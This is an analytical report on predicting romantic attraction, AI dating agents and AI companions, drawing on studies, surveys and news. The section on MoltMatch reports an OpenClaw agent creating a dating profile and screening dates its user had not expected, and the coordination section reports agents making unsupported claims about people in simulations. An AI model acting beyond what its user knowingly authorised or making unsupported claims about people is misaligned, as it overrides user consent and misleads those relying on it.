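Psychologists divide each rating into three parts. The first is how much the rater tends to like others. The ratings Grace gives average 1 point above the overall average of 5. The second is how much others tend to like the person being rated. The ratings Noah receives average 2 points below the overall average. Based on these two tendencies, Grace should give Noah 5 + 1 − 2 = 4. She gives him 6, and the extra 2 points are the third part, which is how much she likes him in particular.

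A matchmaker who knows only how popular each man is will recommend Leo to all three women. This is good advice for any one of them, but they can't all end up with him. If each woman pairs up with a different man, the women's generosity and the men's popularity contribute 15 to the total however they pair up, so only the third part can change the total. The ratings add up to 19 if Hannah is with Leo, Grace with Noah and Iris with Max, but to 13 if Grace is with Leo, Hannah with Max and Iris with Noah.

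So a machine that predicts popularity can help one customer while leaving another worse off. If the same people pair up either way, it can make them happier on average only by predicting the liking that is specific to each pair.

### What machine learning found in speed dates

Companies have long claimed to predict this third part. Chemistry.com and OkCupid said they could find people who would "click", and eHarmony said it could predict long-term compatibility. In a 2012 review of such claims, the psychologist Eli Finkel and colleagues argued that matching people before they meet is unlikely to explain more than a small part of how their relationships turn out.

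*Is Romantic Desire Predictable?* (Joel, Eastwick and Finkel, 2017) directly tested the idea on two groups of American students, 163 in 2005 and 187 in 2007. The students filled in a half-hour questionnaire about their personality, values, attractiveness and what they wanted in a partner. A week or two later, each went on about 12 four-minute dates and rated how much they desired each person they met.

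The researchers analyzed the answers with random forests, a method that builds thousands of decision trees from random parts of the data and averages their predictions. It can detect combinations that nobody specified in advance, for example that outgoing men appeal mainly to women with low self-esteem.

The method predicted up to 18% of the variation in how much students tended to desire others and 27% of the variation in how much others desired them. Desire specific to a pair accounted for more variation than either of these, but the method could not predict it. All but one of the models did worse than guessing the average for every pair, and the exception explained about 1% of the variation.

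Random forests seem able to find a pattern in these data when there is one. When the researchers gave them the students' impressions from just after each date, the models predicted 16% to 29% of the pair-specific part. The best predictor was a feeling of chemistry, which is almost the same thing as desire, so we learn little from this result about what makes people compatible. Random forests also found pair-specific effects that the researchers had planted in artificial data.

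Predicting how established couples will fare is easier, but it doesn't help a matchmaker much, because it relies largely on how people describe their relationship, and strangers don't have one yet. In 2020, Joel and a large team pooled 43 longitudinal studies of couples and found that these descriptions, such as how committed people thought their partner was, predicted the quality of the relationship much better than people's personalities did.

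Some of that predictive power may also be circular. *Predicting relationship quality with itself?* (Kim, Joel and colleagues, 2026) found that a single general factor captures most of the variation in 34 common relationship measures. Someone who is happy with a partner probably gives high marks for trust, commitment and closeness, so one of these answers will predict another.

### Can a language model hear the chemistry?

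Questionnaires don't record how people talk to each other. Before language models, the psychologist James Pennebaker and his colleagues recorded 80 people on speed dates and linked their use of simple, everyday words to how attracted they were, according to Scientific American. Language models can process the whole conversation.

Matz, Peters and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Detect Verbal Indicators of Romantic Attraction?*, gave GPT-4 the transcripts of 964 of the 2007 speed dates and asked it to rate, from 1 to 9, how likely each pair was to exchange contact details. The ratings correlated at only 0.12 with whether the pairs did so. People who read the transcripts did about as well (0.13), but those who watched the videos reached 0.31, so much of the useful information seems to lie in voices, faces and gestures.

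GPT-4 rated conversations with a positive tone higher, though a positive tone had almost no connection with matching. It rated conversations with many words like "not" and "never" lower, though pairs who used them were slightly more likely to match. Its ratings also didn't account for the fact that pairs who talked about money were less likely to match. The human readers made many of the same mistakes.

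This version of GPT-4 dates from June 2023, and today's models are far more capable. But even a better model can't use cues such as smiles if it only has a transcript. A matchmaker also has to make its prediction before the date, when there is no transcript.

### Dates between digital twins

One proposed solution is to simulate the date with digital twins, which are language models that developers instruct to behave like particular people. Two people's twins talk to each other, and the software recommends a meeting if the conversation goes well. Three developers built a prototype called Pixel Societies at a hackathon in March 2026. It creates twins from public data and whatever users supply, according to LLMBase's *Pixel Societies AI Agents Target Dating and Social Matching* (2026), a summary of a Wired article.

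Digital twins are fairly good at predicting people's survey answers. In *Twin-2K-500* (2025), their predictions were 72% accurate, which is 88% as accurate as using people's own earlier answers to predict their later ones. Twins based on two-hour interviews do about as well on another survey. More detail doesn't always help, though. *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration* (2026) cites research in which twins built from extensive survey data were no more accurate than simple ones built from demographic facts.

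*CogniPair* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested a different task, predicting how someone will react to a stranger. It created digital twins of 551 people who had gone on speed dates at Columbia University. The twins predicted matches with 77.8% accuracy, compared with 69.1% for another language-model setup.

These figures mean little unless we know how often always saying "no" would have been right. In Matz and colleagues' data, 23% of pairs matched, so "no" would have been right 77% of the time. For the Columbia dates, we can estimate the figure from a follow-up by the same group, Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Cognibit*. The two weakest methods in that test were right about 42% of the time, and their other scores suggest that they said "yes" to nearly everyone. If so, about 42% of the daters' answers were yes. Always saying "no" would then be right about 58% of the time for one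 person's answer and, if the two people's answers were unrelated, about 82% of the time for a mutual match. The twins' 77.8% is better than the first figure but worse than the second. *CogniPair* uses "match" for both a single person's answer and a mutual match, so it's unclear which comparison applies.

The follow-up also tested a simple formula that used only information from before the date, and it was right 65.7% of the time. An ordinary statistical model scored 75.3%, but it used ratings that people gave after meeting. The group has since retracted some other results because a formula based on length and keywords, not a language model, had produced the scores. In a two-week pilot with 20 users and no control group, eight people had 18 in-person meetings in total, a third of which went badly.

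Shang, Yan and Liu (2025), in *Love First, Know Later*, simulated dates using the same Columbia data. Given one pair that had matched and one that had not, their method ranked the matched pair higher about 60% of the time. Logistic regression, a standard technique that needs no simulation, did so 61% of the time. They write that their method beats the baselines, but it does so only on a second measure, where it scored 0.67 and regression scored 0.66.

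Some tests use no real people. *NBQ* (2026) describes a language model that interviews people to match them. The researchers tested it on artificial respondents, including 50 "true" pairs they had constructed. Such a test can show whether software finds the compatibility its makers defined, but not whether real people would feel it.

### The most careful test so far

*Can Your AI Twin Meet People for You?* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used recordings of video calls between strangers who rated afterwards how much they liked each other, from 1 to 7. The researchers set aside 355 calls between 710 people and built an AI twin of each person from questionnaires and excerpts from that person's other calls. Each pair of twins then had four conversations, after which both twins answered the same question. The researchers compared their answers with the average of the two real people's ratings.

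| Information used | Correlation with real liking |
|---|---|
| Questionnaires | 0.24 |
| Simulated conversation | 0.28 |
| Real conversation, read by the same language model | 0.32 |
| Questionnaires and ratings from other calls | 0.33 |
| Simulated conversation, questionnaires and ratings from other calls, combined by a trained model | 0.38 |

The simulated conversation did almost as well as the real one. But the 0.28 comes from a second round, run after the researchers had seen the first results and fixed several problems. In the first round, which they had planned in advance, the figure was 0.23, slightly below the one for questionnaires. The experiment measured liking after a friendly chat, not romantic interest.

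It isn't clear that the twins detected anything particular to a pair. Two easygoing, likable people will usually like each other, so the average of their ratings will usually be high. The simulated conversations added some information beyond questionnaires and earlier ratings, but each person had only one to three earlier ratings, too few to measure general likability well. The twins may just have measured it a little better. Even when given the real conversation, the twins correctly identified which person liked the other more only 53% to 54% of the time.

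Making the twins sound more like their owners didn't help. In the second round it made the predictions clearly worse, partly because twins trained on their owners' speech repeated whole sentences in about 70% of calls.

Even a weak prediction can be useful to someone choosing among many candidates. With a correlation of 0.28, actual liking for people in the top tenth of a list would average about half a standard deviation above the mean. But if the software mostly detects likability, every customer's list will have much the same people at the top, as with Leo.

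### Public matchmaking in Japan

Japanese governments have used matchmaking software for years, hoping to raise the birth rate. Ehime Prefecture opened a matchmaking bureau in November 2008, which mainly held events for single people. By 2017, a public center in the prefecture also offered computer-suggested matches. The Japan Times (2017) quoted a woman in her 40s who said the system recommended men who had been "under my radar". The software may have helped her even if it couldn't predict compatibility, because it made her consider more people.

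Tokyo's government launched an AI matchmaking app, Tokyo Enmusubi, in September 2024. Applicants have to prove they are single and pass an online interview. By 30 June 2026, about 36,000 people had applied and 16,000 were members, according to The Star's *'Appy marriages* (2026). The app had produced 760 couples in serious relationships, and 265 couples had married.

These 265 marriages involve 530 people, or about 300 people a year. If 2% of the 16,000 members would have married each year without the app, that would be 320 people. The true rate could be higher or lower, but people who do an interview to find a spouse are probably more likely to marry than other single people. The number of marriages will also grow as recent members have time to get engaged.

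The official counts can't show whether the app leads to more marriages, because they don't include a comparison group of equally keen people who had no access to it. The 20,000 applicants who did not become members are not a fair comparison, since some will have failed the checks or lost interest. The counts also can't show whether the AI's matching helps, because they don't include members who received randomly chosen suggestions.

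### Unpredictable, or too little data?

Joel and colleagues lean towards the view that attraction is less like a chemical reaction, in which the right ingredients reliably produce a result, than like an earthquake. On this view, two people become compatible through what happens between them, such as a joke that works or help in a bad week, and no questionnaire can record these things in advance. The failure of the random forests fits this view, as does the finding that similar interests hardly affect attraction at a first meeting.

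But there may have been too little data. One of a man's 181 traits can be paired with one of a woman's 181 in 32,761 ways, and the larger questionnaire covered only 958 dates. Joel and colleagues acknowledge that many tiny effects could add up, as they do in genetics, where researchers need many thousands of people to find them.

The daters were also students of about the same age at one university. In a more varied group, some pair-specific liking would be easy to predict. A 25-year-old will usually prefer another 25-year-old to a 60-year-old, and Hitsch and colleagues found strong preferences of this kind among online daters. But daters can already set an age range, so a matchmaker has to predict more than age preferences to be useful.

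Dating platforms have enough users to look for small effects, but they mostly record what happens before a date. The CoupLink models that Sekiya and colleagues described predict likes well, but much of that accuracy could come from identifying men who like almost everyone and women who get likes from almost everyone.

The evidence on questionnaires favors the skeptics. The evidence on language models is less settled, because the November 2026 results improved when the researchers combined the twins' answers with people's past ratings. If compatibility is partly predictable, records of how someone felt about many past dates may be more useful than a better imitation of how they talk.

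### A trial that would settle it

A trial could isolate the pair-specific part of attraction by using the same arithmetic as in the example of Grace, Hannah and Iris. Researchers would recruit single people of varied ages and backgrounds, and collect questionnaires, interviews and past ratings before anyone met. Each person would then go on three dates with partners chosen by the software and three with partners chosen at random, in random order. Researchers would apply the same basic limits, such as age and wanting children, to both kinds of date, so that obvious choices wouldn't count in the software's favor.

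Because everyone would go on the same number of dates of each kind, generous raters and popular people would affect both sets equally. If people liked the software's choices more on average, the software must have predicted something about the pairs. Nobody should know which dates the software had chosen, since people may try harder with someone they believe is a good match.

Around 1,000 ratings of each kind should be enough to detect a small difference in liking. Detecting a difference in lasting relationships would require a larger trial. If one random date in 50 led to a couple who were still together a year later, researchers would need about 4,000 dates of each kind, involving about 2,700 people in total, to have a good chance of detecting an increase to one in 33.

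A public matchmaking service such as Tokyo's could test whether it increases the number of couples. It could admit a random half of its approved applicants immediately and the rest two years later. Just before the second group joined, it would compare how many people in each group were living with or married to a partner, whether or not they had met through the service.

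## What happens when AI agents write, screen and choose for daters?

An AI dating agent can change who pairs up even if it can't predict compatibility. It can write a hundred messages in the time a person needs for one, turn down candidates its user never sees, and fill a calendar with dates. By the end of 2026, daters could get software that did each of these, though most services still left the final decision to the user.

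### What is on offer

Most people who use AI for dating ask a chatbot to draft messages or interpret the ones they receive, according to ABC News' *AI chatbots hit the dating scene, becoming the lovelorn's modern-day Cyrano* (2026). Hinge has built AI conversation starters and profile feedback into its app. *Hinge-chefen* (Christiansson, 2026) reports that Hinge's chief executive, Jackie Jantos, told the BBC that AI should help users express themselves rather than write for them. Bumble's founder, Whitney Wolfe Herd, said much the same in Axios' *Bumble plans a reset to lure Gen Z back* (2026). But neither company can stop a user from copying a conversation into ChatGPT and pasting the answer back.

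Other tools choose candidates. Tinder's Chemistry picks a few profiles a day, and in August 2026 Tinder was also testing a text-based search, according to Match Group. In March 2026, Bumble announced an assistant called Bee, which asks users about their values, relationship goals and communication style, and tells two people why they might suit each other. The two people then handle the conversation and the date themselves, The Next Web (2026) reported. Bee was then still in internal testing, and in May Bumble planned to release it later in the year. In August, Wolfe Herd said in Bumble's results (2026) that the company was completing a move to a new platform and "transforming our matching algorithms".

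Hinge's founder, Justin McLeod, left the company to start Overtone, a dating app that uses AI and voice tools (Fortune, 2025). Overtone had a waitlist by July 2026. DatingNews expects the app to require more effort from users, apparently through audio and video recordings. While still at Hinge, McLeod told Fortune (2025) that he saw AI as a coach or matchmaker rather than an avatar that dates in someone's place.

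Some newer services also arrange the date. A spokesperson for Amata, which is based in New York, told Axios that it sets up about 2,000 first dates a month (*AI wants to be your wingman*). Users who accept a suggestion buy a $20 "date token", and those who cancel two dates in a row can't get matches for a while. Another service, Known, charges $15 a date, down from the $25 Tan reported in 2025. Its users can't message each other in the app.

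These services are still tiny. If both people on each date buy a token, Amata takes in about $80,000 a month, roughly a thousandth of Bumble's revenue. If one first date in 50 leads to a lasting couple, its dates produce 480 couples a year, compared with around two million weddings a year nationwide. Nobody can yet observe how such agents affect a whole dating market, so the best evidence comes from theory, experiments and similar markets.

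The table shows who does what in each kind of service. The last row describes an experimental site from early 2026 where AI agents court each other for their owners.

| Service | Writes messages | Chooses candidates | Says yes or no |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT and similar chatbots | AI drafts, user sends | User | User |
| Tinder's Chemistry | User | AI | User |
| Bee, as announced | User | AI | User |
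| Known | Nobody, in the app | AI | User |
| MoltMatch | AI | AI | AI |

### Did agents open profiles without permission?

In February 2026, news outlets reported that AI agents had created dating profiles for people without their knowledge. The best-documented case is less clear-cut. The Star's *Hot bots* (2026), an AFP story, describes Jack Luo, a 21-year-old student in California who used OpenClaw, a tool that lets an AI model carry out tasks such as sending emails and buying things. Luo told his agent to join Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and other platforms. The agent made him a profile on MoltMatch and began screening potential dates.

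Luo had not expected this and said the profile didn't show who he really was. But he had told the agent to join platforms without saying which ones, so it didn't go against a clear instruction.

The story's other case is more serious, but an agent may not be to blame. A profile for "June Wu" used photos of June Chong, a freelance model in Malaysia who had no AI agent and had not given permission. Andy Chun, a professor at Hong Kong Polytechnic University, told AFP that a human had probably linked an agent to a fake X account with Chong's photos. That would be ordinary impersonation. OECD's *OpenClaw AI Agent Creates Unauthorized Dating Profiles, Raising Privacy Concerns* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, blames OpenClaw, but an AI system wrote that summary and the OECD does not present it as its own view.

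"June Wu" was the third most wanted profile on the site with only nine matches, so there cannot have been much courting on the site. On a large platform, profiles like Luo's would waste other people's time because some of their owners would not be looking for a partner or would not resemble their profiles.

### Who uses AI help, and who minds?

In June 2026, Match Group surveyed about 1,000 single Americans aged 18 to 39. According to Axios' *Match Group says singles want AI help*, roughly 64% said AI helps them create a stronger profile, start conversations and keep them going, but 47% had a negative view of AI in romantic relationships. The 47% figure is more credible than the 64% figure because Match Group, which paid for the survey, sells AI dating features and has an interest in favorable results.

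A 2025 survey by Pew Research Center, which doesn't sell dating services, found more skepticism among adults of all ages. Half of Americans said AI would make people worse at forming meaningful relationships, and about two-thirds said it should play no role in judging whether two people could fall in love. The questions were about AI in general, not particular tools, and many respondents were married or had never used a dating app.

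The two results in Match Group's survey are compatible, because a man can find it useful to have ChatGPT write his opening line and still dislike getting one it wrote. If most people feel this way, each may use AI to keep up with the others, even though they would all prefer that nobody did.

### When a good message costs nothing

A thoughtful message shows that the sender read the recipient's profile and cared enough to spend ten minutes writing to her. Economists call this a costly signal, and it works only if less interested people don't find it worth sending.

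Suppose a woman receives 100 first messages in a month, 20 from men who are interested in her and 80 from men who write to everyone. If 80% of the interested men write something personal and only 10% of the others do, she gets 24 personal messages, two-thirds of them from interested men. Once a chatbot can personalize every message, all 100 are personal, but only a fifth are from interested men. She would then have to start an average of five conversations to find one interested man, instead of one or two.

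Something like this has happened to job applications. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied written applications for short jobs on Freelancer.com and measured how closely each was tailored to the job. Before language models, employers strongly favored workers who sent tailored applications, but afterwards they no longer did. The researchers then simulated a market in which employers can't learn anything about ability from written applications. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often than in the market before language models, and the least able fifth 14% more often.

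The loss in dating is probably smaller, because first messages were never very informative. Bruch and Newman found that men who wrote longer messages to more popular women got more replies only in Seattle. Fortune (2026) reports that Bumble has dropped its rule that women write first, and that the rule hadn't stopped low-effort messages from either side. Daters can also judge each other by photographs and, eventually, in person. If messages become less informative, photographs will probably matter more, which would hurt people who come across better in writing.

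People can't reliably spot AI-written text. In *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed*, Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2023) asked 4,600 people to tell AI-written self-descriptions from human ones, including some from dating profiles. They were right about half the time, no better than guessing. The language models in that study were much weaker than today's.

They may still become suspicious. In an earlier experiment with Airbnb hosts' profiles, *AI-Mediated Communication* (Jakesch, French and colleagues, 2019), people who believed AI had written all the profiles trusted the hosts as much as people who believed humans had. But people who thought the profiles were a mixture trusted hosts less if they suspected AI had written the text. In *Artificial intelligence in communication impacts language and social relationships* (Hohenstein, Kizilcec and colleagues, 2023), people in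 text conversations felt closer to partners who used suggested replies, but thought worse of partners they suspected of using them.

Together, these experiments suggest that AI help benefits its users as long as nobody suspects it. They also suggest that suspicion will also hurt people who write their own messages. A man who spends an hour on a message may get no reply because it is so well written that the recipient thinks AI wrote it. Clara Sullivan, a 22-year-old student, told the Associated Press that she wouldn't reply to someone if she knew he was sending her AI-written messages, but she would often have no way of knowing.

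AI writing can improve matching when writing skill is misleading. Someone who writes awkwardly in a second language may be just as interested, and just as good a partner, as a fluent writer. AI help also does little harm when the reader cares mainly about the content. Dani Cohen, a 27-year-old business owner, said in the same story that she would rather get an AI-written farewell after a few dates than no answer.

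Platforms can also replace the lost signal with one that software can't multiply. Lee and Niederle (2015), in *Propose with a rose?*, tested such a signal on a South Korean dating site, where users could attach a virtual rose to a few of their proposals. Most users had two roses, and a randomly chosen fifth had eight. People were more likely to accept a proposal with a rose, especially if they were less sought after than the sender. The roses were free, but they were informative because each user had so few. Amata's $20 token may work similarly, as may Overtone's recordings, at least until AI can fake the recordings convincingly.

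A platform could measure the loss by scoring how well each first message fits the recipient's profile, as Galdin and Silbert did with job applications. It could then introduce a writing tool in randomly chosen cities and test whether messages that fit the profile well still predict a reply, a date and a second date in those cities.

### Everyone can ask everyone

Agents also let people contact others with almost no effort. Take a town with 100 single men and 100 single women, where each woman has time for four first dates a month. If each man invites five women, the men send 500 invitations for 400 possible dates, and up to 80% can succeed. If each man's agent invites all 100 women, the agents send 10,000 invitations for the same 400 dates, and at most 4% can succeed. A man who holds back while the others' agents write to everyone risks missing out, even though the town has no more dates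 than before.

Economists call this congestion, and it would arise even if nobody's standards changed. It is separate from the problem in the search model described by Ershov and colleagues, where easier searching can reduce matches because people become choosier.

Agents may also crowd towards the same few people. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, found a comparable problem with computer servers. In their key test, nine agents each had one job and one chance to choose between two servers. One server could take six jobs and the other could take two, so the group could finish at most eight. All nine agents saw the same evidence that the larger server was working.

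With four of the five AI models tested, nearly every agent that gave a valid answer chose the larger server, so groups finished about six jobs. Agents using the fifth, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, sent too many jobs to the smaller server, and their groups finished about five. Groups would have finished 7.4 jobs on average if each agent had independently chosen the larger server with 74% probability.

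The researchers then gave each agent a random number without explaining what it was for. When the nine agents had different numbers, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol finished 7.25 jobs, up from 6, and Gemini finished 7.25, up from about 5. When all nine had the same number, GPT-6.1 Sol did worse than with no number. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 ignored the numbers and always chose the larger server.

Daters have different tastes, so their agents would receive different information. This should spread out the agents' choices, as the different numbers did for two of the models. But if most agents run on the same few models and those models favor the same profiles, popular people could get even more attention.

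In the server experiment, crowding did no harm when the larger server had room for all the jobs or when agents had a second chance to choose. Dating differs because a full server has space again in the next round, while a popular woman who finds a partner is no longer available, so a rejected man has to try someone else.

How much of a burden this is depends on whether people or agents spend the time. If 100 men agree on how to rank 100 women and each proposes to his favorite first, the Gale-Shapley algorithm needs 5,050 proposals over 100 rounds. At one round a week, that would take people almost two years, but agents could do it in seconds. Agents could therefore relieve congestion if they settled the rejections among themselves and sent people only on dates that both sides were likely to want. People would then get close to the stable matching that Hitsch and colleagues predicted for daters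 who can search with almost no time or effort. But agents would have to identify what their users want before the users meet anyone, and the evidence on predicting attraction gives reason to doubt that they can.

As more users adopt agents, a platform could track how many invitations it takes to get one first date. If that number rises while dates per person stay flat, agents are causing congestion. If people go on fewer first dates but a larger share lead to a second, the agents are sorting matches usefully. The platform should also publish how first dates are distributed across users, since the average could hide a growing number of people who get none.

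### One agent each, or one for everyone?

Congestion is easier to avoid if one system handles everybody's requests. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared two arrangements in 77 simulated scenarios. In one, each user had a separate agent, and the agents could message each other. In the other, a single agent, called the coordinator, served all the users.

The table shows Claude Opus 5's results in three of the four settings. The figures for the first two are shares of the best possible result. The clinic figures are the share of urgent patients whom the agents booked on time while also finding a new appointment for the patient they displaced.

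| Setting | One agent per user | One shared agent |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers sharing a computing budget | 30% | 64% |
| Programmers sharing a release deadline | 81% | 92% |
| Clinic, patients give all the facts in one call | 71% | 83% |
| Clinic, facts arrive over several calls | 70% | 85% |

In the fourth setting, groups of 4 to 16 people ordered food or booked a trip together, and one person in each group had a special request. The coordinator met the request about twice as often as the separate agents did.

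The separate agents failed in different ways. With Claude Sonnet 5, the share of agents that did anything about the computing budget fell from 66% in groups of four to 10% in groups of sixteen. In the group orders, someone had nearly always sent the special request to the agent that placed the order, but that agent often ordered before the message arrived. With the two Claude models, the agents also made unsupported claims about people in more than half of the group-order runs. Claude Opus 5, one of the two models, identified these claims, and the researchers did not check its judgments against human judgments.

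Better rules closed some of the gap. In the clinic, three added instructions, including one to book the patient before ending the call, raised the separate agents' success with Claude Opus 5 from 71% to 95% across all scenarios, above the coordinator's 84%. The coordinator did not get the same instructions, so this doesn't show that separate agents are better, but it suggests that using one agent per user isn't bound to fail.

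The scenarios resemble dating in that a clinic calendar has a limited number of slots, like a person's free evenings. The agents' unsupported claims are also a concern for software that describes its user to a stranger. But Paliskara and colleagues did not study dating, and the resources in their scenarios, such as a computing budget, had no preferences. In dating, a person may refuse a match that would have been best for the group. The researchers also knew the best outcome, while nobody knows in advance how happy each possible couple would be. Their results therefore apply fairly well to arranging dates but poorly to choosing partners.

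Most matchmaking services already use a shared agent, meaning one system for all their users. Known, Amata and Tokyo's public app do this, and so does Singapore's FirstDate, which matches government workers by algorithm, according to SEXTECHGUIDE's *Dating Appdates Oct '26* (2026). Such a system can suggest someone else when a popular man already has three dates that week. MoltMatch is the exception because it gives each person their own agent.

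Unlike the coordinator in the simulations, though, a company that charges per date has a reason to arrange more of them. If its matchmaker sent users on more dates than they needed, they could be better off with their own agents, which would at least have no reason to prolong the search. A dating company could compare the two systems by randomly assigning whole cities to one or the other and counting kept appointments, second dates and people who got no dates.

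### Stricter or looser than the user

People often state requirements that they would drop for the right person. Suppose a woman tells her agent that she wants a tall man who has a degree, doesn't smoke and lives nearby. If half of men meet each requirement and the four are unrelated, about 62 out of 1,000 men meet all of them. If she would overlook any one shortcoming, she would consider about 312 of the 1,000.

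The difference grows when the men have agents too. If their requirements are equally demanding and unrelated to hers, strict agents on both sides would leave about 4 possible dates out of 1,000, and flexible ones about 98. Strict agents would therefore make couples more alike in whatever people list, such as education or race, and leave more people with nobody to meet. This could be the main way agents increase sorting, since they can do it without understanding attraction.

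An agent can also screen too loosely. Known's AI voice interviewed Marie Lansley, a 36-year-old in San Francisco, for about 15 minutes about her upbringing, education and past relationships. Weeks later it suggested a man, with a written explanation of why they might suit each other. He wasn't her type, and she didn't want to pay $15 to meet him, according to South China Morning Post's *No more swiping?* (2026). A person can rule out most strangers from a photograph without being able to say why, and an interview may miss those preferences.

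Sometimes a user needs an agent that applies her criteria loosely, as with the woman in Ehime whose matchmaking software suggested men she would have overlooked. An agent may be more useful than a list of profiles for making the case for an exception, because it can explain what a man without a degree has in common with her.

An agent that learns from behavior instead of stated requirements could still stop showing people of other races to a user who usually passes over them, as could a platform that ranks profiles by predicted likes. The user would have no setting to switch off and might never find out. So it matters whether agents treat a user's past choices as a rule or keep testing them by sometimes suggesting people the user would usually pass over.

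A dating service could test whether its agent screens too strictly by adding a few randomly chosen people the agent had rejected to each user's matches, without identifying them. If users wanted to meet these people again about as often as the agent's picks, the screening would be too strict. Comparing the race and education of the two groups would also show whether the agent was making couples more alike than they would be if users chose for themselves.

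### Better agents for those who pay

A paid agent might write better, answer faster or get to suggest its user before others. Some of these advantages would only move partners from one person to another, as with the app that helped half the men in a town at the other half's expense. If wealthier people bought the better agents, they would be more likely to find partners and poorer people would be more likely to stay single. Who stays single affects household inequality more than who marries whom, so even a small shift could be important.

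Date fees could have a similar effect, because whether someone pays depends on income as well as interest. Amata's $20 token discourages people who aren't serious, but it is a much bigger sacrifice for a cleaner than for a lawyer. Five dates cost $100, more than three months of an app subscription at a typical $30 a month.

But general chatbots make a large advantage less likely. In Match Group's survey, 74% of singles said they used ChatGPT, which anyone can use for free. If free tools write and advise almost as well as paid ones, AI could narrow the gap between people who can afford a human matchmaker or dating coach and those who can't. It would also help people who have little time to search because they work long hours for low pay. Paying would still matter if the platform sold something chatbots can't provide, such as a place at the top of other people's lists.

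Any advantage would also shrink as more people paid. If only one man in ten has an agent that answers within seconds, he may get the first date, but if all ten have one, they are all paying without gaining an advantage over each other.

There is little direct evidence on this. A service could gather some by giving its paid agent free to randomly chosen lower-income users in some cities and to nobody in others. If the recipients found more partners and other people in their cities found correspondingly fewer, the agent would be changing who pairs up without creating more couples. If the recipients gained and the others lost nothing, giving more people access would produce more couples and narrow the gap between rich and poor in finding partners.

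## Do AI companions replace human partners or lead people towards them?

An AI dating agent helps its user look for a partner, while an AI companion takes the partner's place. Some people use apps made for this, such as Replika, where a user builds a relationship with one character, or Character.AI, which offers many. Others flirt with ChatGPT. Companions can leave more people single only if many people use them and those users become less likely to find a partner or more likely to lose one.

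### How many people use them?

The most reliable figures come from surveys of randomly selected people. In Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026), a February survey of 5,119 American adults, 4% said they used chatbots for companionship and 3% said they used Character.AI. The share who reported using chatbots for companionship was 7% among adults under 30, 6% at ages 30 to 49, 2% at 50 to 64 and 1% among older adults, according to Pew's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026). Neither question mentioned romance, so the share of adults with an AI romantic partner is probably lower.

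A second random sample gave a much higher figure. AP-NORC's *Young adults are leading the way in AI adoption* (2025) found that 16% of adults had used AI for companionship at some point. FOX 10 Phoenix's *Here's how Americans say they're using AI, according to poll* reports that about a quarter of those under 30 had done so.

Other surveys asked more directly about romance or companion apps, but most relied on people who had signed up to answer questionnaires online. The Institute for Family Studies' *Counterfeit Connections* reports a 2025 survey by the Wheatley Institute, a family research center at Brigham Young University, which asked nearly 3,000 adults whether they had ever chatted with an AI that simulated a romantic partner. Talker Research's *1 in 10 Americans have had a flirty conversation with AI* (2026) covers 2,000 adults. Rainie and Husser's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026)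 covers emotional and social uses of AI in general, while Verasight's *Few Americans have used AI companion apps* (2026) covers only companion apps. Global Dating Insights' *Use of AI in Online Dating Surges* reports figures from Match Group's 2025 survey, which included only single people.

| Survey | What people reported | All respondents | Youngest group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, random sample | Using chatbots for companionship | 4% | 7% |
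| Talker Research | Having had a flirty conversation with a chatbot | About 10% | 27% |
| AP-NORC, random sample | Ever having used AI for companionship | 16% | About 25% |
| Match Group, singles only | Having interacted romantically with AI | 16% | 33% |
| Wheatley Institute, 2025 | Ever having chatted with a simulated romantic partner | 19% | 31% of men, 23% of women |
| Rainie and Husser | Any of several emotional or social uses of AI | 27% | 36% |
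| Verasight | Ever having tried a companion app | 35% | Not reported |

Men report moderately more use than women. *Men Are Flirting With AI Chatbots More Than You Think, Survey Reveals* (Fike, 2026) reports that 15% of men and 8% of women in the Talker survey had flirted with a chatbot. For the broad range of uses that Rainie and Husser counted, the figures were 30% of men and 24% of women.

### Why do the estimates differ so much?

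Many people try an AI companion and don't go back. Of the 35% in Verasight's survey who had tried a companion app, fewer than a quarter called themselves frequent users, and more than a quarter had used one only once. This probably also explains much of the gap between the two random samples, because AP-NORC counted anyone who had ever used AI for companionship, while Pew asked about current use.

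The surveys also count different things. An accompanying report, *The Rise of AI Companions* (Rainie, 2026), lists romantic chat among the uses that made someone a companion user, along with asking for personal advice and using AI for amusement. For its city rankings, Match Group counted people as having "interacted with an AI companion" even if they had only used AI to write a dating profile or message, according to *SLC leads nation for AI romance* (Axios, 2025). It isn't clear whether Match Group's national figure of 16% includes them too.

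The highest estimate of AI romance, 28% of adults, comes from a survey by Vantage Point, a counseling firm. The Independent reported that Apple's Siri was the fourth most popular platform for these relationships. Siri is mostly a tool for setting timers and making calls, so many of the 28% were probably not describing a romance.

Online panels add errors because some members click through the questions without reading them. Even a few careless answers can outnumber true reports of a rare behavior. When Pew researchers asked members of one online panel in 2022 whether they were licensed to operate a nuclear submarine, 12% of those under 30 said yes.

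The Wheatley Institute's 19% is also too high as a national figure. Its results by age and sex average 27% for young adults and 12.5% for older ones. People aged 18 to 30 make up about a fifth of American adults, so the national figure should be around 15%. An average of 19% would require nearly half the sample to be young. The researchers recruited 1,000 extra young adults and seem not to have corrected the total for this.

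Few users of AI companions describe the relationship as romantic. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues asked Character.AI users to describe their relationship with its chatbots in a few keywords for *Living with AI Companions* (2026). Among the 331 who were still using chatbots a year later, 42% described a supportive companion and only 3.6% a romantic or intimate partner. If they are typical of the 3% of American adults who use Character.AI, roughly one American adult in a thousand has a romantic partner there. Others have AI partners on other platforms, and some people may not admit to having one. But Verasight's *Few Americans would consider AI as a romantic partner* (2026) found that 88% of adults were "not likely at all" to consider one.

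A few percent of American adults use AI for companionship, more of them young than old, and fewer treat it as a partner. Figures of 20% or 30% include people who tried it once or used it for something else.

### The case for substitution

According to the substitution hypothesis, people with an AI companion are less likely to look for a human partner because they already have some of what a partner would give them. The companion is available late at night, remembers what they said about their day and doesn't turn them down. In the Wheatley Institute's 2025 survey, 21% of those who had chatted with a simulated partner preferred talking to AI over talking to a real person.

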